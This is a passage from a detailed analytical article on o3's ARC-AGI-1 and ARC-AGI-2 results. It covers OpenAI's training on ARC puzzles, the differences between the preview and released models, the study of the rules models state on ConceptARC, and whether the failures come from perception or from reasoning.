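His complaint about the name is harder to dismiss, because the model OpenAI sold as o3 was not the one it had announced under that name. A customer who had watched the livestream could easily have expected to get the announced model.

### Five differences between the two models

ARC Prize listed what had changed, largely on the basis of what OpenAI had told it.

| | o3-preview | Released o3 |
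|---|---|---|
| Model | The model tested in December | A different model |
| Input | Text only | Text and images |
| Compute | A level OpenAI has not sold | Less at every setting |
| ARC training | Three quarters of the public training puzzles | None directly |
| Tuning | – | Tuned for chat and products |

The fall from 76 to 53 percent can't be attributed to any one of these five changes, because the only comparison available includes all of them at once. Some may even have raised the score, partly hiding the effect of others that lowered it. The prompt did not change. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) note in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that ARC Prize used the same one for all its later tests on ARC-AGI-1.

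Image input is the least likely cause, since ARC Prize gave both models the puzzles as text. It could have mattered only if learning to handle images had weakened the model's ability with text.

The change of model is hard to assess because OpenAI has said little about it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the new model had a different architecture and was smaller. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes ARC Prize as saying that "all released o3 compute tiers are smaller" than the version it had tested. A compute tier is the amount of computing a model may use for an answer, not the size of the model, so The Decoder may have misread the statement.

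The term "product tuning" is similarly vague. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said on a livestream that the company had optimised the released model for speed, cost and real-world use, so its benchmark results might differ. He still thought it was a much better model. ARC Prize said only that the tuning brought both strengths and weaknesses.

ARC Prize disclosed that OpenAI had told it to set two controls for o3-preview, the usual reasoning effort and an additional "sample" parameter. Customers who bought o3 could set only reasoning effort. In ARC Prize's tests of later models, according to Beger and colleagues, a puzzle counts as solved if either of two independent attempts is right. o3-preview had six attempts from which to produce its two answers. Going from two attempts to six is about 1.6 doublings, and o3-preview gained about 1.6 points per doubling between its two settings. At that rate, the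 extra attempts would add only two or three points, though the first few attempts may add more than later ones.

The length of the attempts probably mattered more. At o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, $4.16 buys at most 52,000 tokens, about a sixth of what o3-preview used per puzzle at its low-compute setting. o3-pro may have produced more text if OpenAI does not bill for every parallel attempt. But o3-pro did no better than o3 for eight times the money, which suggests that the released model had little more to gain from moderate increases in compute.

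o3's mathematics score also fell, which training on ARC puzzles can't explain. In December, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved just over 25 percent of FrontierMath. The released model scored about 10 percent when tested by Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath. Epoch used a newer version of the test, with 290 problems instead of 180, and its result matched a lower score that OpenAI had also published in December, apparently for a setting with less compute. The fall may therefore have had more to do with compute than with the change of model. In either case, the released o3 would likely have scored below 76 percent on ARC-AGI-1 even if OpenAI had trained it on the puzzles.

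ARC Prize could have helped to separate these causes by giving the released o3 six attempts at each puzzle and taking the most common answer. Even at 50 cents an attempt, this would have cost $300 for the Semi-Private set. A score for o3-preview trained without the ARC puzzles would also have helped, but only OpenAI could have produced it.

### Which puzzles OpenAI trained on

According to ARC Prize's December report, OpenAI trained o3-preview on "75% of the Public Training set". In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell gives the number as 300 of the 400 training puzzles. None of these puzzles counted towards o3-preview's four scores.

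Later descriptions are less precise, and their errors change which puzzles o3 appears to have been trained on. ARC Prize's April post says that the training included 75 percent of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", and The Decoder repeats this. Taken literally, that would be 750 of the 1,000 puzzles, including at least 350 from the three evaluation sets. Ord wrote that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75 percent of the "public test set", which most readers would take to mean the 400 Public Evaluation puzzles on which ARC Prize then scored it.

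The scores count against Ord's wording. If OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 300 of the 400 Public Evaluation puzzles and the model had learned their solutions, it would have scored around 94 percent, by solving nearly all of those 300 and about three quarters of the other 100. At the low-compute setting, it scored only 82.8 percent.

### The missing result

ARC Prize labelled o3 "tuned" on its December chart, but not o1. It also wrote that it had not yet tested a version of o3 without the ARC training and did not know how much of the performance came from that training. Critics' main objection to the announcement was that the chart appeared to compare two generations of the same kind of model, when one of them, o3, had been trained on ARC puzzles.

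Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, argued that an ordinary viewer of the livestream would have thought o3 took the test with only the few examples in each puzzle, as a person would. Sam Altman had not made this clearer when he said, in a sentence he left unfinished, that OpenAI did target the test but had not done specific work for it. Thom Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, said he would have hoped that a model close to AGI would no longer need training on a particular task. The scientist Adan Becerra wanted to see results for the model without training on ARC puzzles, and Chollet publicly agreed that this would have been best. Mitchell had asked in a footnote whether o3 could do as well without that training. She had been similarly disappointed by the winners of the 2024 contest, because part of ARC's appeal for her was that a solver should need hardly any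 training on such puzzles.

Chollet's own definition of intelligence gives the critics some support. His 2019 formula puts relevant experience in the denominator, so a model that scores 76 percent after practising on 300 similar puzzles is less intelligent, by that measure, than one that gets the same score without having seen any. Nobody can calculate the formula for a real model, so it can't be used to measure the difference.

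*ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went further and argued that "probably most" of o3's performance came from the ARC data. The author's reason was that OpenAI would have published a score for the model without ARC training if it had been as good. The author soon took back the accusation of cheating, put the word in quotation marks and apologised, but stood by the main argument.

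### OpenAI's denial

OpenAI employees denied fine-tuning o3 for the test. One wrote that the model behind all of the company's o3 results was "fully general". He said that the ARC puzzles were a tiny fraction of its training data and that OpenAI had done no further training on any one subject at the end. Chollet added that, as far as he could tell, the company had not generated extra ARC-style puzzles to train on, which many contest entrants had done.

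OpenAI's denial rules out training a copy of the finished model on ARC puzzles alone and entering that copy. OpenAI could still have included the 300 puzzles in the reinforcement learning used to train o3 itself. The LessWrong author read the denial this way, and nothing OpenAI said contradicts that reading. A model can learn much more from 300 puzzles by attempting each one many times than by reading them once with their answers. Holding back a quarter of the training puzzles would also make sense if OpenAI wanted to use them to check the model's progress, though the company has not said why it did so.

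If the denial is accurate, it weakens the argument from OpenAI's silence. A company that fine-tunes a copy of a model still has the original and can quickly test both, but one that mixes the puzzles into general training would have to repeat some of that training to get a version without them. ARC Prize did write of "the ARC-untrained model" as if it existed, but this may only have been loose wording.

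The released o3 was a different model from the earlier one, and OpenAI may have trained it on different data. That could explain why the released model had no ARC training, which some people found suspicious because a company can't easily remove something a model has already learned.

### The case for the training

The simplest defence of training o3 on ARC puzzles is that the training set exists for that purpose. One reply to the LessWrong post said, "They did what the test specified! And they didn't even use all of it." Practice shows a model how to write out a grid and what kind of problem it has to solve, and people also need a demonstration before they can do most useful jobs. Each hidden puzzle has its own rule, so knowing the rules of 300 others does not give the model the answer.

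Another commenter pointed out that nobody had complained about the previous record holders, which trained on ARC much more heavily. The MIT system used test-time training, which continues during the test. It scored 28 points less than o3-preview on the Semi-Private set, so o3-preview still did very well if trained systems are the right comparison. Marcus objected, with reason, that OpenAI's and Chollet's charts left the MIT system out.

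The post's author replied that people use ARC-AGI in two ways. In the contest, researchers fit a system to the training puzzles and test how well it works on new ones. People comparing commercial language models want to know how a general model handles a kind of problem it was not prepared for. Nobody thought the contest winners were more intelligent than o1 because they had beaten it on ARC. OpenAI had prepared o3-preview the way contestants prepare their systems, but the public compared it with models that supposedly had not been prepared this way. The author also doubted that a capable model needs 300 puzzles to learn a format that a prompt could explain.

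This reply seems right about the comparison with o1, which is a separate question from whether OpenAI cheated. OpenAI followed the rules and told ARC Prize about the training, which ARC Prize disclosed in its report the same day. However, o1's training data may well have included the public ARC puzzles by accident, so the missing label does not prove that o1 was trained on none.

OpenAI could in principle have kept the Semi-Private puzzles used for scoring, because its servers had received them earlier, when ARC Prize tested GPT-4o and o1. There is no evidence that it did, and the puzzles would have arrived without their solutions.

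### How much of the gain remained

The released o3, which had no direct training on the puzzles and used much less compute than o3-preview, scored 60.8 percent at high effort, compared with 35 percent for o1. This is the closest substitute for the missing result, and it does not support the view that most of o3-preview's performance came from ARC data.

Ord made a similar comparison before the complete run was available, in response to the claim that the released o3 kept "most of the qualitative new capability". Using 30.7 percent as o1's score, he calculated that o3-preview had gained 45 points with six samples and the released o3 had gained 22 at medium effort. He concluded that the released model kept "somewhere around half" of the improvement, and was impressed that it did so at a much lower cost.

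The later run supports that claim more than Ord's. At 60.8 percent, the released o3 kept 30 of the 45 points, or two thirds. Measured from o1's high-effort score of 35 percent, it kept 63 percent of the gain. "Most" was therefore numerically correct once o3 had time to finish, though whether points on this test measure "qualitative" capability is a separate question.

A 15-point gap remains between the released o3 at high effort and o3-preview with six samples. ARC training could account for all of it or hardly any. It could even account for more than 15 points if OpenAI improved the model in other ways between December and April, but the known changes in compute and tuning seem more likely to have lowered the score than raised it.

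ARC Prize thought the released model had probably been exposed to ARC indirectly, because the puzzles are public. Beger and colleagues later found preliminary signs that AI models had overfitted to the digits that stand for the puzzles' colours.

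## o3 on ARC-AGI-2

The version of o3 that OpenAI released did far worse on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that ARC Prize had launched three weeks earlier, than on ARC-AGI-1. At medium effort, it solved about 3 percent of the new puzzles, compared with 53 percent of the old ones. People's average score was about the same on both tests. Sceptics could take the drop as a sign that o3's earlier success was shallow, but ARC-AGI-2 was also designed to be hard for models like o3.

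### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

According to the *ARC-AGI-2* paper, work on the new test began in late 2021, long before reasoning models existed. Its designers changed the puzzles but kept the coloured grids, the handful of examples and the two permitted answers.

ARC-AGI-2's designers dropped from the evaluation sets every puzzle that an entry in the 2020 contest had solved, because exhaustive search could evidently solve those. They also replaced the 100 Private Evaluation puzzles, which four contests had reused. Those contests had given out roughly 10,000 scores, and entrants could learn a little about the hidden puzzles from each one. Each new evaluation set has 120 puzzles, and the designers matched the sets so that average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point from set to set.

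The new puzzles generally have larger grids, more objects and more concepts. Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles had one main rule, such as "objects fall down". Many of the new ones combine rules, in four ways:

- **Several rules at once.** In one puzzle, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects and fits each into the hole of the same shape.
- **Dependent steps.** The solver places objects one after another, and the position of each depends on where the previous one went.
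- **Rules that depend on context.** The solver stacks shapes at the side of the grid, but the colour of their outline determines which side.
- **Symbols defined within the puzzle.** Some objects stand for something else, and the solver has to work out what.

Puzzle e3721c99 is an example of the last kind. Its grid contains several coloured rectangles with holes, which serve as a key, and other shapes with holes. If the rectangle with two holes is red, for example, the solver has to colour every shape with two holes red, whatever its size or outline. ARC Prize (2025) reported in its launch announcement that AI systems checked such puzzles for symmetry, tried mirroring and even identified connected elements, but did not treat the symbols as having meaning.

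ARC Prize had studied where reasoning models failed and designed new puzzles around those weaknesses. This is a legitimate way to build a test, but it means o3's score was bound to fall somewhat. No leading reasoning model had solved any of the examples in ARC Prize's announcement.

### How well people did

ARC Prize tested the candidate puzzles on 407 people, who worked alone at computers in a conference room. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and participants' pay included $5 for each puzzle they solved. Their performance had no clear relationship with programming experience, mathematical background or any other trait they reported.

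The designers kept a puzzle for the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. The launch announcement lists this as a score of 100 percent for a "human panel", but the figure combines the successes of hundreds of members of the public, each of whom saw only some of the puzzles. The Decoder wrongly reported that a panel of ten experts had reached 100 percent.

The requirement of two successes is also easy to meet. According to ARC Prize's summary of the *ARC-AGI-2* paper, an average of nine or ten people tried each puzzle. A puzzle that only one person in five could solve would still have a 56 percent chance of being solved by at least two of nine people. Some of the puzzles may therefore be too hard for most people.

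The average person did much worse than the panel. According to the first version of the *ARC-AGI-2* paper, from May 2025, the average participant solved 66 percent of the puzzles they attempted. The January 2026 version keeps the number but describes it as the share of all attempted test grids that people solved. The two measures differ because people who worked faster count for more in the second. Participants solved 62 percent of the test grids if the candidate puzzles that the designers later threw out are included.

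Many other sources, including The Decoder and Epoch AI's page on *ARC-AGI-2*, give the human average as 60 percent. That figure comes from the launch announcement, which appeared two months before the paper and before the last test session. ARC Prize did not explain how it calculated the figure, but a note under the table indicates that it is for the Semi-Private set. The 66 percent seems to cover the whole collection, including the public training set, where the designers put the puzzles that most people found easy. If so, 60 percent is the better number to compare with o3's score, because o3 was tested on the Semi-Private set.

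It is also almost exactly what Mechanical Turk workers averaged on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with two attempts. The similarity seems to fit ARC Prize's claim that the new test kept "the same relative ease for humans", for which the launch announcement's only evidence was that at least two people had solved each puzzle. But the two groups differed in pay and working conditions, and the designers had removed the puzzles that hardly anyone could solve. The new puzzles also took people five to ten times as long, depending on the source. *ARC-AGI-3* gives about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, but the *ARC-AGI-2* paper's own average is 2.7 minutes, or about 160 seconds.

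### o3's scores

The table combines ARC Prize's estimates for o3-preview with results from its later tests of the released model. The prices are those ARC Prize gave at the time.

| Model and setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle | Basis of ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, low compute | 75.7% | about 4% | $200 | Estimate |
| o3-preview, high compute | 87.5% | up to 15–20% | Thousands of dollars | Estimate |
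| Released o3, low effort | 41% | 1.9% | $1.22 | Test, April 2025 |
| Released o3, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% | $2.52 | Test, April 2025 |
| Released o3, high effort | 60.8% | 6.5% | $0.83 | Test, about June 2025 |

ARC Prize never ran o3-preview on the full new test. It based its 4 percent estimate on partial results from ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that it had carried over into ARC-AGI-2, and it didn't say how many there were. o3-preview had solved 75.7 percent of the old Semi-Private set. Even if the search programs of 2020 could solve half of that set, as they could on the Private Evaluation set, and o3-preview solved all of those puzzles, it must also have solved about half of the rest. Either the puzzles carried over were unusually hard for o3-preview, or ARC Prize adjusted the estimate in some way it didn't describe.

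The high-compute figure is even less certain. The announcement suggested only that o3-preview could "potentially" reach 15 to 20 percent at very high compute. Press coverage mostly repeated the 4 percent figure, which makes the drop look larger than it may have been. The high-compute score of 87.5 percent is comparable to the 15 to 20 percent estimate, not to the 4 percent or the released model's 3 percent.

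If both estimates are right, each doubling of computing would have added 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points, close to the 1.6 that o3-preview gained on ARC-AGI-1. At 2 points per doubling, getting from 4 percent to the 85 percent required for the grand prize would take about 40 doublings, or roughly a trillion times as much computing. ARC Prize likewise states on its *ARC-AGI-2* web page that "Log-linear scaling is insufficient". The trend is unlikely to stay linear over that range, but more samples alone were clearly not going to solve the test.

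ARC Prize measured the released o3's scores, which were very low. On 120 puzzles, 2.9 percent is three or four correct answers, and the difference between low and medium effort is about one puzzle. When ARC Prize first tried high effort, it got answers to only 15 puzzles, and 6 percent of those, or one puzzle, were right. It later published a score of 6.5 percent in *We tested every major AI reasoning system*. The run that produced this score cost a third as much per puzzle as the medium-effort run in April, presumably because OpenAI had cut o3's price. o3-pro scored 4.9 percent at $7.55 a puzzle.

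The designers of ARC-AGI-2 generally don't treat scores this low (under 5 percent) as meaningful, because a model can get them from "noise-level heuristics or incidental pattern fits". This means that a crude method will occasionally fit a puzzle, not that a model can fill in a whole grid correctly by chance. The search program that won the 2020 contest scored 1.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, only about two puzzles fewer than the released o3 at medium effort. On ARC-AGI-1, the search program had scored 17 percent and o3 had scored 53 percent. The new test could not distinguish the two systems, so in April 2025 ARC Prize still considered ARC-AGI-1 the more sensitive tool for comparing models.

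The high-effort score is above the 5 percent line, but by less than one standard error.

### The December forecast

When o3-preview's scores came out in December 2024, Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's report that o3 might score under 30 percent on ARC-AGI-2, even at high compute. He expected a smart person to score over 95 percent without training.

Chollet was right about the released o3 by a wide margin. His forecast for o3-preview at high compute is consistent with the later estimate of 15 to 20 percent, but nobody tested that forecast. He based his forecasts on early results, and they were unusual because he was helping to choose the puzzles and could still make the test harder.

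Chollet's claim about humans remains unproven. An average of 60 or 66 percent does not contradict it, since he was writing about a smart person and participants' accuracy varied considerably. But participants attempted only about 26 test grids per session on average, so few if any can have worked through a full evaluation set. They also had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved puzzle, which gave them a reason to skip hard ones and probably lowered the averages. The two people who had scored 97 and 98 percent on ARC-AGI-1 may have been the sort of people Chollet had in mind, but there is no comparable result for ARC-AGI-2.

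### Shallow search or accumulated errors?

One explanation for o3's much lower score on ARC-AGI-2 is that it had solved ARC-AGI-1 by shallow search, trying short combinations of familiar operations until one fitted. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* estimates that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two reasoning steps. The computation needed for search grows quickly with the number of steps. ARC Prize also found that reasoning models could consistently discover and apply one rule, or very few, but struggled when several rules interacted, which is how a search limited to short combinations would fail.

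So would a model that reasons properly but makes mistakes. If it gets each step right with probability r, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting through n steps is

rⁿ

If the model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it solves 90 percent of one-step puzzles, 81 percent of two-step puzzles and 59 percent of five-step puzzles. Its ability is the same in all three cases, and its score falls only because the puzzles are longer.

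This effect must have lowered o3's score, but 59 percent is far above 3 percent. At 90 percent reliability for each step, a puzzle would need about 33 steps to bring the score down to 3 percent. People solve these puzzles in two or three minutes, which would leave them about five seconds per step. The rules also allow two answers, so if mistakes were random, a model that succeeds 59 percent of the time would get at least one answer right 83 percent of the time. It could also catch some of its mistakes before answering by testing its rule on the example pairs.

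The calculation fits o3's real scores better if every ARC-AGI-1 puzzle is assumed to take a single step. The released o3 would then get each step right 53 percent of the time, and over five steps its score would fall to 4 percent, almost exactly its actual score. But if the old puzzles average two steps, the reliability per step is 73 percent and the predicted score rises to 20 percent.

The predicted score rises further if the model is good at some puzzles and bad at others, as real models are. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time on half of the puzzles and 16 percent of the time on the other half also averages 53 percent on single steps. It would still solve about 30 percent of five-step puzzles, nearly all of them from the half it is good at. Even on the single-step assumption, o3-preview's 75.7 percent gives a predicted score of 25 percent, far above ARC Prize's estimate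 of 4 percent.

A more plausible explanation is that many of the new puzzles contain one step that o3 could hardly ever do. If it succeeded 90 percent of the time on each of four steps and 5 percent of the time on a fifth, it would score 3.3 percent, so the puzzles need not have 33 steps. The hole-counting puzzle fits this explanation. A model that never realises that the rectangles are a key will fail on every attempt, however carefully it carries out the other steps. ARC Prize described examples of such failures but did not count them, so it is unclear how much of the fall they explain.

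Larger grids may also explain part of o3's lower score on ARC-AGI-2. In the experiment described earlier, enlarging the grids alone made o1-mini fail most of the puzzles it had solved before. ARC-AGI-2 increased both the size of the grids and the number of rules, so its scores don't show how much each contributed. A set of puzzles with equal-sized grids and one to five rules each could isolate the effect of adding rules. Accumulated errors would make the score decline gradually with each added rule, while a missing ability would make it drop sharply as soon as a puzzle required that ability. Telling the model the rule and asking it only to apply it would also help separate failures to find a rule from failures to carry it out.

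The drop in o3's score is therefore weak evidence that it solved the earlier puzzles by shallow search. It is good evidence that o3 handled simple rules much better than interacting ones, but a model can also find simple rules by reasoning. The way ARC Prize chose the new puzzles weakens the inference further. It removed puzzles that machines had already solved, added ones aimed at the models' weaknesses and kept only those that people could do. Any system with weaknesses that people don't share would have scored lower on the new puzzles, whether or not it had solved the earlier ones by search.

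In its mid-2025 comparison of models, ARC Prize drew the broader conclusion that their uniformly poor performance "strongly suggests all the frontier AI reasoning systems share common limitations". That was a reasonable description of the models of the time, especially as ARC Prize had found some of those limitations before it wrote the puzzles. But they were not permanent limits of the approach, since Chollet and colleagues report that a system built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 54 percent by the end of 2025.

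## Whether reasoning models find the intended rules

o3's low scores on ARC-AGI-2 left open how it had solved the easier puzzles. Mitchell had asked in December 2024 whether it used the kind of abstraction that ARC was meant to measure, and in October 2025 her group at the Santa Fe Institute published a partial answer. Beger and colleagues had the released o3 and two rival models state a rule along with each answer. About 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with a rule other than the one the puzzle's designers had in mind, compared with about 7 percent of people's.

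### The ConceptARC experiment

The study used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in the ARC format that Mitchell and two colleagues had made earlier. According to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), it covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten tasks, and each task has three test grids, for 480 in all. Each puzzle isolates one concept and should be easy for people, whereas an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle may combine several.

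Beger and colleagues gave o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 almost the same prompt that ARC Prize had used for o3-preview. The models saw the grids as rows of digits or as images, and in some runs they could write and run Python code. The models had one attempt per test grid. The human results came from participants in the 2023 study, who saw images. The table gives the percentage of correct grids.

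| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | 68.3 | 67.9 | 6.7 | 18.1 |
| o3, medium effort | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, medium | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73.0 | – |

On text, o3 at medium effort did slightly better than the average person. More reasoning effort helped it and Python did not. On images the pattern reversed, because o3 could use Python's image-processing tools to work out what was in the picture. (Claude's text score is partly a matter of formatting. It rises from 60 to 72.5 percent if correct grids in the wrong format count.)

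### How the team judged the rules

The researchers compared each stated rule with the one the designers had written down. They called a rule intended if it captured the designers' concept, unintended if it fitted all the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit the examples. One person classified each rule and a second reviewed it. As a check, four people independently classified 192 of the rules, and pairs of them agreed 85 percent of the time on average.

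In one puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. The models received the colours as digits, and Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This fitted the examples and gave the correct answer, but only because of which digits stood for which colours, and it would usually fail if the colours were renumbered. Gemini gave a very similar rule, while o3 found the intended one.

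o3 took the same kind of shortcut elsewhere. In a puzzle about above and below, it proposed overwriting certain cells with "the largest non-zero colour". No colour is larger than another, but the misplaced colour had the higher digit in both examples.

### What the correct answers rested on

Every figure in the next table is a percentage of that solver's correct grids. The models worked from text at medium effort, with Python.

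| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

The human figure is less certain than o3's because nearly a fifth of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding those raises the share of people's correct answers that came without the intended rule from 7 to 9 percent. If every unclassified rule had missed the concept, the share would be 26 percent, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but people who wrote vague rules may well have understood the puzzle less clearly than those who wrote precise ones.

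Beger and colleagues describe unintended rules that fit every example as different from the ones people find, not as wrong. The difference still seems to matter in practice, because o3 was much less accurate when it stated an unintended rule. It stated an intended rule for about 275 of the 480 test grids and got 96 percent of those right. It stated an unintended rule for about 137 and got only 55 percent right.

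More reasoning did little to fix this. Without Python, raising o3's effort from low to medium produced about 42 more correct grids, but only about 16 more with the intended rule. These are small differences from single runs, but they are consistent with the team's impression that some of the strangest rules appear when simpler ideas have failed and the model searches for any description that fits. For a puzzle about extracting a repeated pattern, o3 wrote a five-step procedure that included deleting the background cells from each row and finding the shortest repeating sequence in what remained. The procedure worked on the examples, but a person looking at the picture would be unlikely to think of it.

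### What a stated rule can show

The rule a model writes down may not describe how it produced its answer, and the same is true of people's explanations. The model could find the grid one way and then write a plausible explanation. The team found that o3's text answers matched its stated rules 98 percent of the time, but this consistency doesn't show that o3 used the rules to find the answers. Outsiders can't settle this without access to o3's hidden chain of thought.

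The rules also varied between runs. When the team ran o3 on 48 of the test grids three times each, its rule fell into the same class all three times for only 54 percent of the grids, though the overall share of rules in each class barely changed. These shares therefore describe o3's general tendency better than its method on any particular puzzle.

The comparison with people is also flawed because the people saw pictures while the models saw digits. People who had to work from digits might take numerical shortcuts too, but nobody has tested this. The study did not test o3's high-effort setting or o3-preview. Harder puzzles with several concepts may leave less room for shortcuts than ConceptARC does.

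The team also ran one preliminary experiment on ARC-AGI puzzles. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&" and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. Its score on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles fell from 77 to 63 percent in one run and from 81 to 67 percent in another. On the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, it fell from about 23 to about 15 percent. The rules of the puzzles had not changed, so Beger and colleagues concluded that training on ARC had fitted such models too closely to the digits. GPT-5.2 may instead be worse at reading grids of punctuation. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would help separate these explanations, because it would break numerical shortcuts without introducing unfamiliar symbols.

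### When the score is too low

With images, grid accuracy instead understated how often the models found the intended rule, because they often stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid. At medium effort with Python, o3 produced the correct grid 29 percent of the time but stated the intended rule 40 percent of the time. The figures were 6 and 24 percent for Gemini and 7 and 14 percent for Claude.

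When o3 received the tasks as images instead of text, its rate of correct grids fell by 46 points, but its rate of intended rules fell by only about 17. The team found visual errors in about half of o3's image answers, such as misjudging the size of the grid or placing an object slightly off. Judging o3 by its image score alone would therefore miss concepts that it could state in words.

ARC Prize gave o3-preview its puzzles as text, so this result doesn't justify revising the December scores upwards. But models can misread grids in text too, and some of o3-preview's failures look like misreadings.

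### The puzzles o3-preview failed

At high compute, o3-preview failed 34 of the public puzzles. ARC Prize called them "straightforward for humans" and printed three (c6e1b8da, 0d87d2a6 and b457fec5). One shows single blue squares and some rectangles. Willison described the solution as drawing lines between the blue squares and turning any rectangle that a line crosses blue. He was reassured that he could still solve a puzzle that o3-preview had failed despite using thousands of dollars of computing.

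This puzzle may be ambiguous. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) show one that matches Willison's description and point out that it has two reasonable solutions. The examples don't make clear whether a rectangle should turn blue if a line only touches its edge, and the test grid contains such a case. Their system was allowed two answers and gave one for each reading. o3-preview could have done the same, so the ambiguity does not fully excuse its failure.

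Systems that existed at the time could solve some of the other puzzles that o3-preview had failed. Drori, Longhitano and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning*, combined many models and methods, including programs that they checked against the example pairs. They solved nine of the 34 failed puzzles (26.5 percent), counting a puzzle as solved if any method solved it, which is a generous standard.

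In the most informative analysis of the failures, *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar sorted the public puzzles by the total number of cells in their example grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles but struggled above about 512 cells, while o3-preview could handle up to about 4,096. People's success on the same puzzles, as measured by LeGris and colleagues, did not depend on size. o3-preview beat the average person on small puzzles but did worse on the largest ones.

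Large grids are difficult for a model because it receives them as text, one row after another. Two cells that touch vertically can be 60 tokens apart, so the model has to piece together any object that spans several rows. It then has to keep track of its position while writing an answer that can take 1,800 tokens. In several of the failed attempts, Bober-Irizar thought o3-preview's approach was clearly right, but it produced a grid of the wrong size or skipped a row. In earlier work, he and a colleague had let older models try each puzzle both row by row and column by column, which raised their scores by up to a factor of two.

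He concluded that ARC-AGI-1 had understated the reasoning of earlier models and that the December result overstated o3's improvement. Most of the public puzzles have around 1,024 cells, between the old limit and the new one, so a model that learned to handle somewhat larger grids would suddenly solve many more of them, even if it reasoned no better than before.

Size alone does not prove the point, because larger grids may also contain more objects and need more steps. The earlier result with o1-mini is better evidence. Bober-Irizar enlarged 39 puzzles by doubling every row and column, which left the rules essentially unchanged, and o1-mini solved only 8 of them. Some failures were to be expected, because o1-mini doesn't reliably solve the same puzzle twice. When he retested it on 57 puzzles it had solved once before, it solved only these 39 again, or 68 percent. At that rate, it should have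 solved about 27 of the enlarged versions if size made no difference. He could not repeat the experiment on o3-preview because he had no access to it.

### Separating perception from reasoning

A model has a perception limit if it fails to work out what is in the grids, such as which cells form an object. Its failures should increase with grid size, change with the format and become rarer when it is given a correct description. A model with a reasoning limit can fail to find the rule even with a perfect description, so it should also fail on small grids when the rule is difficult enough. A model may also find the rule but apply it incorrectly. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) treat these execution errors separately, and o3-preview's skipped rows may be among them.

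One way to separate the first two limits is to have a model describe each grid before it sees the others. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*. A model first described each image separately in words, so it could not compare inputs with outputs to look for a rule. A model then received all the descriptions along with the images and tried to solve the puzzle. On Mini-ARC, a set of small ARC-like puzzles, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8 to 20 percent. The researchers also read through the models' reasoning on three sets of puzzles and traced roughly 80 percent of the failures to perception.

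That percentage probably overstates the role of perception. The team assigned each failure to the earliest mistake, so when a model misread a grid and would also have missed the rule, they counted only a perception failure. In their Mini-ARC sample, failures to find the rule rose from four to nine once the descriptions had removed some of the misreadings. Even with the descriptions, GPT-4o still failed four fifths of the puzzles. Writing the descriptions also gave the model more text to think with and prompted it to pick out objects, which is arguably part of the reasoning.

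The study used images and older models, so it provides little direct evidence about o3-preview. A similar experiment on text would give a model the same puzzles as rows of digits, as enlarged grids and as accurate lists of objects with their colours and positions. If the lists let the model solve most of the puzzles it otherwise failed, perception was the main obstacle. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023) compared raw grids with object descriptions for earlier GPT models. It also introduced puzzles with a single row of cells, which remove the problem of vertical alignment. OpenAI could run such tests on o3-preview, but it has not published any.

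### What this means for the December score

Critics who suspected shortcuts were partly right, since a model given the puzzles as text can produce a correct grid by relying on an incidental pattern in the digits. But o3 gave the intended rule for nearly three quarters of its correct answers on ConceptARC, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it merely tried combinations until one worked.

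As a rough estimate, if the same share of o3-preview's correct answers at low compute had rested on intended rules, it would have solved about 55 percent of the Semi-Private puzzles in the intended way. o1 scored 35 percent at its high setting, counting correct answers reached by any rule. The share may well differ on harder puzzles, but it would have to fall below half to erase o3-preview's lead. Shortcuts are therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement over o1. Better reading of large grids could explain more of it, but the published results do not show how much.

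## Later models on the same tests, and their cost

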